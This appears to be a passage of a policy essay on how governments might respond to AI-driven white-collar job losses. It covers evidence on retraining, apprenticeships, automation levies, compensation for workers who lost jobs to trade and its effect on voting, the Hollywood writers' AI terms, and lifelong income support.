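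The main federal retraining programme has a weak record. A large randomised evaluation in the early 2010s offered some job seekers one-to-one help from staff and others the same help plus money for training. The staff help raised earnings, but the evaluators found no clear further gain from the training money. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) examines over 23 million records from 2017 to 2023 and finds that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation, and many returned to their old field. Participants' wages often rose, but people tend to enrol just after their pay has collapsed, so some of the increase would have happened anyway.

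A more encouraging study deals with that problem by comparing trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. According to Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job* (2025), Karen Ni and colleagues found that training benefited displaced workers even in occupations at risk of automation. Workers from jobs highly exposed to AI gained about a quarter less than those from less exposed jobs. People who choose training may still be more determined than those who don't, and matching on past pay and occupation can't fully correct for that.

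Studies of the retraining in Trade Adjustment Assistance also disagree. An official evaluation found that participants earned less than similar workers four years later. Benjamin Hyman, who also studied the programme's wage insurance, found that participants gave up about $10,000 in earnings while training but were about $50,000 ahead after ten years. Some government investigators approved more petitions than others, so he could compare workers whose chances of getting help differed for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

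Part of the disagreement is about timing, since an evaluation that stops after four years counts all of the lost earnings but only some of the later gain. But Hyman also found that the yearly advantage had disappeared by the tenth year. Even workers who retrain successfully may need to retrain again, and AI could make that necessary sooner.

The best results come from training tied to a particular industry. These programmes screen applicants, teach skills that local employers want, and help people with problems such as childcare. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials and found that participants' earnings rose by 12 to 34 per cent, mainly because they moved into better-paid occupations. But the programmes turn away many applicants, so a version open to everyone would probably achieve less. Most participants also started on low wages, and raising the pay of someone who used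 to earn $90,000 is much harder.

### What to train for

Several of the most successful programmes trained people for computer support and junior office jobs in finance. These were sensible choices in the 2010s, but AI may now remove the jobs that the programmes' success depended on.

*Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need new jobs over the next decade. Much of the job growth would be in health care, construction and management. Only about one in seven of these workers could move to a new job with little or no retraining, and roughly 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential such as a licence. Some of those requirements protect patients and householders, but others mainly protect people who already have the licence, and a state could relax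 these at almost no public cost.

Workers can calculate how long a new occupation must last to justify the cost of retraining, even though nobody can promise that it will last. To use invented figures, suppose a year-long course costs $15,000 in fees and $50,000 in lost wages, and raises later pay by $13,000 a year. It takes five years to pay for itself. A ten-week course that costs $13,000 in total and raises pay by $5,000 a year takes less than three. If the new job disappears after four years, only the short course will have paid for itself. The longer course is less risky for someone who is already unemployed, because she gives up less in wages.

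Ni and colleagues found that exposed workers who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29 per cent less than those who chose more general training. This is a reason to doubt the standard advice to learn AI skills, though their data end in 2023. Nursing and electrical work look safer through the early 2030s because they combine physical tasks with legal responsibility. But a 55-year-old accountant may not be able to do either job, and a large influx of trainees would push down pay.

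An employer's commitment to hire is better evidence of demand than a forecast. A government could base part of a college's funding on how many trainees still have a job after two years, instead of how many enrol. Colleges would then have a reason to drop courses for disappearing jobs, but also to reject older applicants, so the payment would have to be higher for people who are harder to place.

### The missing first jobs

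Rachel Lipson, a former adviser to the Biden administration, argues that the right help for young workers depends on why employers aren't hiring them. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) describes four possible reasons: beginners lack the right skills, employers can't find suitable candidates, there are too few junior jobs, or beginners cost too much for what they produce. Training helps only if beginners lack skills. If there are too few jobs, it leaves them better qualified but still unemployed.

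Apprenticeships address both skills and cost, because apprentices learn while doing paid work that is worth something to the employer. *How to Expand Degree Apprenticeships* (Bay, 2026) describes programmes in which apprentices also earn a college degree, which suits office professions where employers expect one. New Jersey has spent over $40 million since 2019 on nearly 6,000 apprentices in fields such as health care and education, or about $6,700 each. *Final Report of the Evaluation of the Growing Apprenticeship in Nontraditional Sectors* (Meidlinger, Obadan and Walsh, 2026) found that the New Jersey apprentices' employment rate was 15.7 percentage points higher than before they started. This overstates the programme's effect if some enrolled because they were out of work and would soon have found a job anyway.

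France has spent heavily on a much larger programme. After a 2018 reform and generous bonuses for employers, the number of new apprenticeships rose from about 320,000 a year to about 850,000 in 2023. Most of the growth was among students in higher education, many of whom would probably have found work without a subsidy. The government has since cut the bonuses.

A small hiring subsidy can change an employer's decision. The insurer that expected to lose $4,000 on a trainee, because software might take over the job, would hire one for a subsidy of $5,000. But if employers would have hired 90 trainees without the subsidy and hire 100 with it, the state pays $500,000 for ten extra jobs, or $50,000 each. Paying only for hires above a firm's recent average would cut that cost, although growing firms would still be paid for people they planned to hire anyway.

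The Future Jobs Fund, a British programme launched in 2009, gave unemployed young people temporary subsidised jobs. Two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to have an unsubsidised job than similar young people who had not taken part. But they had been doing work that employers still needed people to do. Six months in a subsidised job drafting letters would be poor preparation for an office where software drafts them.

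*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the November 2026 report behind the estimate of 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs, also considers movement between jobs. The subtitle given by the Burning Glass Institute describes AI as narrowing the first rung of office careers while opening new routes between jobs "for those who can reach them". For example, a receptionist with an AI assistant might be able to do work that once required a paralegal's training. Such routes help people who already have some experience more than those with none.

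RAISE US, the non-profit that published the report with the institute, is testing ways to help both groups. The Rockefeller Foundation lists paid apprenticeships, short courses matched to employers' needs, and incentives for firms to retrain staff instead of dismissing them. None of these creates much demand for beginners by itself. If AI does the routine work juniors used to learn from, employers will also have to redesign junior jobs around checking AI's work and dealing with clients, and decide who pays for the time that takes.

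### Levies and slower adoption

A levy on employers who replace staff could raise money for these measures and discourage the least useful automation. Lomax (2026) reports in *AI job displacement risks civil unrest, UK study warns* that young Britons are among those who want one. In the earlier example of ten competing firms, a firm that replaced a worker saved $50,000 and bore only $6,000 of the lost sales, so a levy of more than $44,000 would have made the replacement unprofitable. But if the worker would have found a similar job within weeks, the same levy would prevent an improvement that harmed almost nobody.

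A levy also requires someone to decide which jobs AI replaced, and a new insurer that never employed claims clerks would pay nothing. Taxing the technology avoids having to decide which jobs were replaced, but makes useful AI more expensive too. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated the best tax on industrial robots at between 1 and 3.7 per cent, far too low to stop most automation. American unemployment insurance is a simpler model. It already charges higher taxes to employers who lay off more people, whatever the reason, though a hiring freeze doesn't raise their taxes.

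Other proposals would slow adoption directly, through minimum staffing levels, rules requiring a qualified person to do certain tasks, or limits on AI development and data centres. If such rules spread the loss of 9.6 million white-collar jobs over ten years instead of three, the average job would last 3.5 years longer. If automating each job saved $50,000 a year, firms and their customers would give up about $1.7 trillion in savings.

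The benefit could be similar in size. Davis and von Wachter estimate that losing a job costs a worker 1.4 years' pay more when unemployment is high than when it is low. If a slower pace spared 9.6 million people earning $90,000 that extra loss, they would keep about $1.2 trillion. They would keep more if retirements covered most of the job cuts at the slower pace, and less if unemployment never got that high at the faster one. The $1.7 trillion probably overstates the cost to the country, because automating a job adds little to national output while the person who used to do it is unemployed.

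These sums are too rough to settle the argument, but they suggest that slowing down isn't obviously foolish or obviously worth it. The case for it is strongest if governments use the extra years to prepare. A delay also has harms that the sums leave out, such as worse medical care if the same rules hold back useful AI in hospitals. One country's rules may just move the work abroad, and people who benefit from a rule meant to be temporary will have a reason to keep it.

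### What governments had adopted by late 2026

The US government has mostly chosen training. The Department of Commerce's *America's Talent Strategy* (2025) calls for more apprenticeships and for directing federal money to employer-led training. Since July 2026, federal grants for low-income students can also pay for job courses as short as eight weeks. Neither measure is tied to signs of displacement. The automatic extension of unemployment benefits still depends on the level of general unemployment, so it could miss a crisis confined to office work.

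Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with the problem, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). She and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, founded RAISE US to work with states and large employers instead. RAISE US started with over $500 million and pilots in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, according to Boak's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, and it is considering corporate tax changes that would reward firms for keeping people employed.

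Maryland's part of the work shows how early these efforts are. *Governor Moore Announces New Workforce Partnership RAISE US*, from the Maryland Governor's Office, promises more paid service-year places in health care and education, a fund for new ways to help people change careers, and support for displaced workers who start businesses. Lipson argues that if the shock is small, governments that acted early will have "spent modestly on reforms worth making anyway". That is a fair defence of spending on this scale. At New Jersey's cost per apprentice, $500 million would pay for about 75,000 apprenticeships, while Brookings counts 6.1 million people in exposed jobs who would find it hard to adapt.

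## Whether preparation would prevent a backlash

A plan can leave displaced workers better off without making them less angry, but the fifth premise requires it to do both. Support could calm people in three ways. Compensation makes up for a loss after it happens. Insurance reduces fear beforehand because people know what they would receive. A say in decisions can make an unwelcome outcome seem fair.

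| Mechanism | Example in the claims office | Who might react less | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compensation | Dismissed analysts receive much of their lost pay | People who lose jobs | The money doesn't replace what they miss most |
| Insurance | All 100 staff know what they would get | People who still have jobs | Staff don't know about it or don't believe it |
| A say | Staff negotiate which work the software takes over | Both groups | The talks change nothing |

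### American votes and help for workers who lost jobs to trade

Most of the evidence on compensation comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the lapsed US programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, compared changes in the president's vote with local layoffs. His data covered 22,287 applications for help, on behalf of 2.1 million workers, in the eight years before the 2004 election. Job losses to foreign competition reduced George W. Bush's vote by about 0.2 percentage points nationally but by 4 points or more in the hardest-hit counties, according to Good Authority. Bush lost fewer votes where the government had approved help for more of the harmed workers.

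*Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011) reports a national effect of one lost vote for every 7.1 lost jobs. If the loss of 9.6 million white-collar jobs had the same effect, a president would lose about 1.4 million votes, or 0.9 per cent of those cast in 2024. This estimate may be too high, because voters reacted much less when jobs disappeared for reasons other than foreign competition. Support can therefore prevent only a modest loss of votes, though that can be enough to decide a close election.

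Margalit's comparison can't show that the help itself calmed voters. Counties where officials approved more applications may have differed in other ways, such as having stronger unions or better-organised employers. *Trump and trade* also reports only an association between this kind of help and lower support for Donald Trump in 2016.

Kim (2021), in *Bureaucratic Behavior in the Political Economy of Trade*, came closer to showing cause and effect. Like Hyman's study of retraining, Kim's relies on chance in whether an application goes to a lenient or a strict official. Kim compared changes in the Republican vote across 2,499 counties between 2000 and 2008, when a Republican was president. Help for workers increased support for the president's party in areas that Chinese imports had hit hard, but not in areas they had hit lightly.

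*Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, a later article from this research, reports that help even lost the president's party votes in lightly hit areas. It suggests that the help alerted voters who hadn't thought of trade as a local problem. The government announced each approval and named the country whose competition had caused the layoffs, and local newspapers reprinted the announcement.

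Slow help can also do political damage. The law gave officials 40 days to decide an application, but in 2009 they took 153 days on average. Balcazar and Lee (2025), in *Bureaucratic Constraints on Supporting International Integration*, compared the speed of 192 investigators and found that a fairly slow one took about 120 days longer than a fairly quick one. Counties whose applications happened to go to slower investigators moved further towards Trump in 2016, especially where unions were active.

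Trust in the government also fell among union members in those counties, but not among other residents. Most of these members had probably not lost their own jobs. They heard about the delays from colleagues, at meetings and in group chats. This is some of the best evidence for the insurance mechanism, because it suggests that people in work judge their own protection by how the government treats people who are laid off. But few office workers belong to a union, so fewer of them might be reassured by a good scheme or angered by a bad one.

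These results are about votes for or against politicians. Only *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* studies demands to stop the source of the job losses, which are closer to a backlash against AI. Counties with a history of successful applications for trade adjustment assistance made fewer requests for protection from imports, even when the comparison covered only the steel industry. If AI is similar, generous support might reduce demands for bans and staffing rules. But the comparison doesn't rely on applications being assigned to officials by chance, so other differences between the counties may explain part of the result.

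### Benefit cuts and the Brexit vote

Britain is a test of the opposite approach, because its government cut support. The benefit cuts, which began in 2010, ranged from about £180 a year per working-age adult in the City of London to over £900 in Blackpool. Thiemo Fetzer compared districts before and after the cuts. He estimated that in a district with average cuts, they raised the vote share of the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, by 3.5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the election. Leave won the 2016 referendum by less than 4 points, and Fetzer concluded that Remain could have won without the cuts.

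Support for the party grew faster in hard-hit districts only after the cuts began, which makes this stronger evidence than a simple comparison of rich and poor places. In surveys that followed the same people for years, Fetzer also found a shift among those who lost housing benefit. However, the districts with the largest cuts were also poorer and had lost more industry, and other grievances may have grown there at the same time. People also tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains, so a new benefit might calm them less than an equal cut would anger them.

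Jane Gingrich asked more directly whether welfare spending changed how workers exposed to automation voted. Using election surveys from several European countries, she found that exposed workers were more likely to support right-wing populists, and that higher social spending did little to weaken this link. The result is discouraging, but it is weak evidence about the effect of spending, because governments may spend more where workers are already in trouble, which would hide some of the benefit.

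Generous benefits don't seem to remove the fear of AI either. In their experiment, Battiston and colleagues found similar results in the United States, Germany and Italy, even though a German analyst who loses her job gets much more support than an American one. Across the three countries, 66 per cent of people who had read no political message expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. This counts against the insurance mechanism, but the survey asked about jobs in general, and a German could expect many jobs to disappear without fearing for her own income.

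### New jobs, lower prices and fairness

People may want other jobs more than anything else in return for the ones they lose. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a survey of 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States, taken in spring 2024, before AI could do much office work unaided. A majority in every country wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60 per cent in Italy and South Korea to over 80 per cent in Britain.

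The survey also asked how strictly governments should regulate AI at work in scenarios where it affected jobs and profits differently. Demand for strict rules fell sharply when the scenario included new jobs as well as job losses. This was true across the political spectrum, and supporters of radical-right parties were as sensitive to jobs as anyone else.

Demand for strict rules was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit. Respondents apparently objected more to job losses that benefited nobody than to those that benefited shareholders. Economists similarly object to so-so technology, which replaces workers without saving much money. Respondents were judging imagined cases, so their answers are weak evidence of how a dismissed analyst would feel if the new jobs went to other people.

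In the experiment by Magistro and colleagues, information about benefits also made automation seem fairer. Participants who read only about the jobs and wages that would be lost when a firm automated gave the decision an average fairness score of 3.23. The average was 0.45 points higher among those who read, without figures, that some jobs would disappear, others would appear and prices might fall. It was only 0.14 points higher among those who saw exact figures for jobs, wages and prices, according to the appendix.

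The researchers suspect that people who read the vague version imagined larger gains than the figures showed. A government that wanted quick approval would therefore be tempted to stay vague, and would risk more anger later if the gains turned out to be small. Participants ranked retraining first among the possible policies, whatever they had read.

These experiments test whether an outcome seems fair, but people also care how an employer reaches a decision. Allan Lind and colleagues interviewed nearly 1,000 people who had been fired or laid off. About 17 per cent of those who felt their employer had handled the dismissal unfairly had filed a legal claim, compared with about 1 per cent of those who felt it had been handled fairly. Some of the people who felt unfairly treated had probably been dismissed illegally, and people who had decided to sue may have remembered the process as worse than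 it was. Even so, the gap is large, and explaining a decision honestly costs an employer very little.

### What the Hollywood writers won

The screenwriters' agreement of September 2023 shows what a group of professionals can get by bargaining over AI. Besides letting writers refuse to use the technology, it included these terms:

- Studios can't treat text from an AI as a writer's work or as source material, so they can't have an AI produce a draft and pay a writer the lower fee for adapting it.
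- A studio that gives a writer AI-generated text has to disclose it.
- Studios have to meet the union at least twice a year to discuss how they use AI.
- Many television series need a minimum number of writers, whatever tools they use.

The agreement ended the strike, and 99 per cent of the writers who voted approved it. Bargaining worked in the sense that matters for the fifth premise, because organised action stopped and regular meetings replaced it. However, pay was the main issue, so the AI terms don't fully explain the outcome. Hollywood's actors approved their own agreement a few weeks later by only 78 per cent, and its AI terms were a common reason for voting against it.

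The writers still disliked AI after the agreement. In December 2024, their union urged the studios to sue technology companies that had trained AI on film and television scripts. The agreement's rules on how studios use AI also didn't protect writers when a studio cancelled a series. There were about 42 per cent fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the season before, mostly because studios made fewer series and the strike had stopped production.

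Timing probably helped the writers. In 2023, AI couldn't write a usable script, so studios gave up little by agreeing not to rely on it. An insurer whose software already drafts most of its letters would have much more to lose from similar terms, and its staff would have less power to insist on them. Office workers are therefore likely to get better terms if they negotiate before the software works well. Social Europe's *Putting People at the Heart of the AI Revolution in Finance* recommends a standing arrangement, such as the committee at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo where management and unions discuss AI. Nobody seems to have measured whether the committee makes staff more accepting of AI.

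### Why support might fail to calm people

Money doesn't restore lost social status, and more of it might not have changed the votes of the routine workers Kurer studied, who turned to the populist right while they still had their jobs and pay. This is a good argument against relying on cash alone, but a weaker one against support that leads back to work, such as wage insurance. Even with that support, a claims analyst who takes a job at $65,000 has still lost status. The reaction to Britain's benefit cuts suggests that money also matters politically.

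People may not believe promises to help displaced workers. vanden Heuvel (2026), in *From Universities to the Vatican, the AI Backlash Can’t Be Ignored*, doubts that anyone expects displaced professionals to get more help than car and textile workers did. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, cites polls in which only 15 per cent of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI and only 31 per cent trust their government to regulate it responsibly.

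This distrust has a rational basis. According to *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay posted by Vandenbroeck, those who expect to gain from a new technology have a strong reason to promise compensation while they need political support for the technology, but that reason disappears once it is in wide use. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse long after the trade deals were in place, which fits this pattern.

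The best reply is to commit the money early, so that workers do not have to trust an AI company's good intentions. Swedish employers pay into the job security councils every year, whether or not they are dismissing anyone. Staff can go to court to enforce a right written into their employment contracts. A law is easier to undo than a contract, but people already receiving benefits under it would oppose repeal.

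Help may also come too late to change how people vote. The essay cites research by Alan Jacobs and Mark Kayser, which found that European voters who turn to far-right parties after an economic loss tend to stay with them. If so, a benefit that starts two years late could relieve hardship but have almost no political effect. Equitable Growth (2026) also lists fast delivery of help among its lessons for AI from an earlier programme for displaced workers.

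Public opinion about AI still seems to be changing, since concern has recently fallen among Americans aged 50 to 64 and risen among those under 30. Officials can also work faster when they have to. After the government made speed a priority, the average time to decide on trade assistance fell from 107 days in 2002 to 38 days in 2003.

Visible preparation may itself alarm people, as help for workers apparently did in counties that trade had hardly affected. Battiston and colleagues' balanced message, which promised both to promote AI and to protect workers, had a similar effect. It raised by 4 percentage points the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene. It also made people more likely to mention job losses, but less willing to sign a petition. The promise apparently drew attention to the problem while making people feel less need to act on it themselves.

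Preparing for job losses is less likely to alarm people who already expect them. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found pessimism about jobs in a survey of 37 countries, and most Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities. Most of them already believe the warning that a new benefit would imply. A government could reduce the risk of alarm further by improving ordinary unemployment insurance instead of announcing an AI emergency fund. But better insurance can't reassure people who haven't heard of it, so a government that wants to reduce fear has to publicize it to some extent.

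### A full salary for life, and no work

Suppose a government paid every displaced office worker her old salary, adjusted for inflation, until she reached pension age, but no employer ever needed her again. Paying 9.6 million people $90,000 each would cost $864 billion a year, about 3 per cent of a $30 trillion economy. A country that AI had made much richer could afford it.

Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein found in German data that people who retired by choice stayed about as satisfied with life, because more free time made up for less income. People who had to retire against their will became less satisfied. The displaced analyst might too, even though she would keep her income, because she wouldn't have chosen to stop working.

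What others call her also seems to matter. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues followed Germans who had been unemployed for a long time and then officially retired. They became noticeably more satisfied, although they weren't working before or after and their incomes didn't rise. The likely reason is that society expects unemployed people, but not pensioners, to look for work. A government might therefore do better to call the lifelong payment "early retirement" than "unemployment benefit". That could work for a 58-year-old analyst, but a 30-year-old would find it hard to think of herself as retired.

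If millions of people were out of work at once, each might feel less ashamed. Andrew Clark found in British surveys that unemployment harmed people's well-being less, especially men's, when more of those around them were also unemployed. But people who stop blaming themselves may start to blame someone else, which could make a backlash more likely.

Long unemployment has often led to resignation rather than revolt. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village that had lost its textile mill. People there had more free time than ever, but their library borrowing fell by about half and they took less part in politics. They were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of having no work from those of having no money. Displaced professionals on full pay would have the time and means to organise, and might be less resigned.

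The closest case is probably German coal mining, which employed about 600,000 people in the late 1950s and ended in 2018. For much of that period, companies and governments avoided forced redundancies by moving miners to other pits or retiring them early. In later years, underground workers could stop working at about 50 and receive payments until their pensions began. Miners protested in large numbers in 1997 when the government planned faster cuts, and they won a slower timetable. But Germany had no dispute as bitter as the British miners' strike of 1984–85.

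In 2025, however, the far-right AfD narrowly came first in the party vote in Gelsenkirchen, a former mining city with one of the highest unemployment rates in Germany. One city is weak evidence, and immigration and poor public finances also played a part. But the payments went to miners who already had jobs, not to the young people who would once have followed them into the mines. A lifelong salary for displaced office workers would similarly leave out graduates whom employers never hired.
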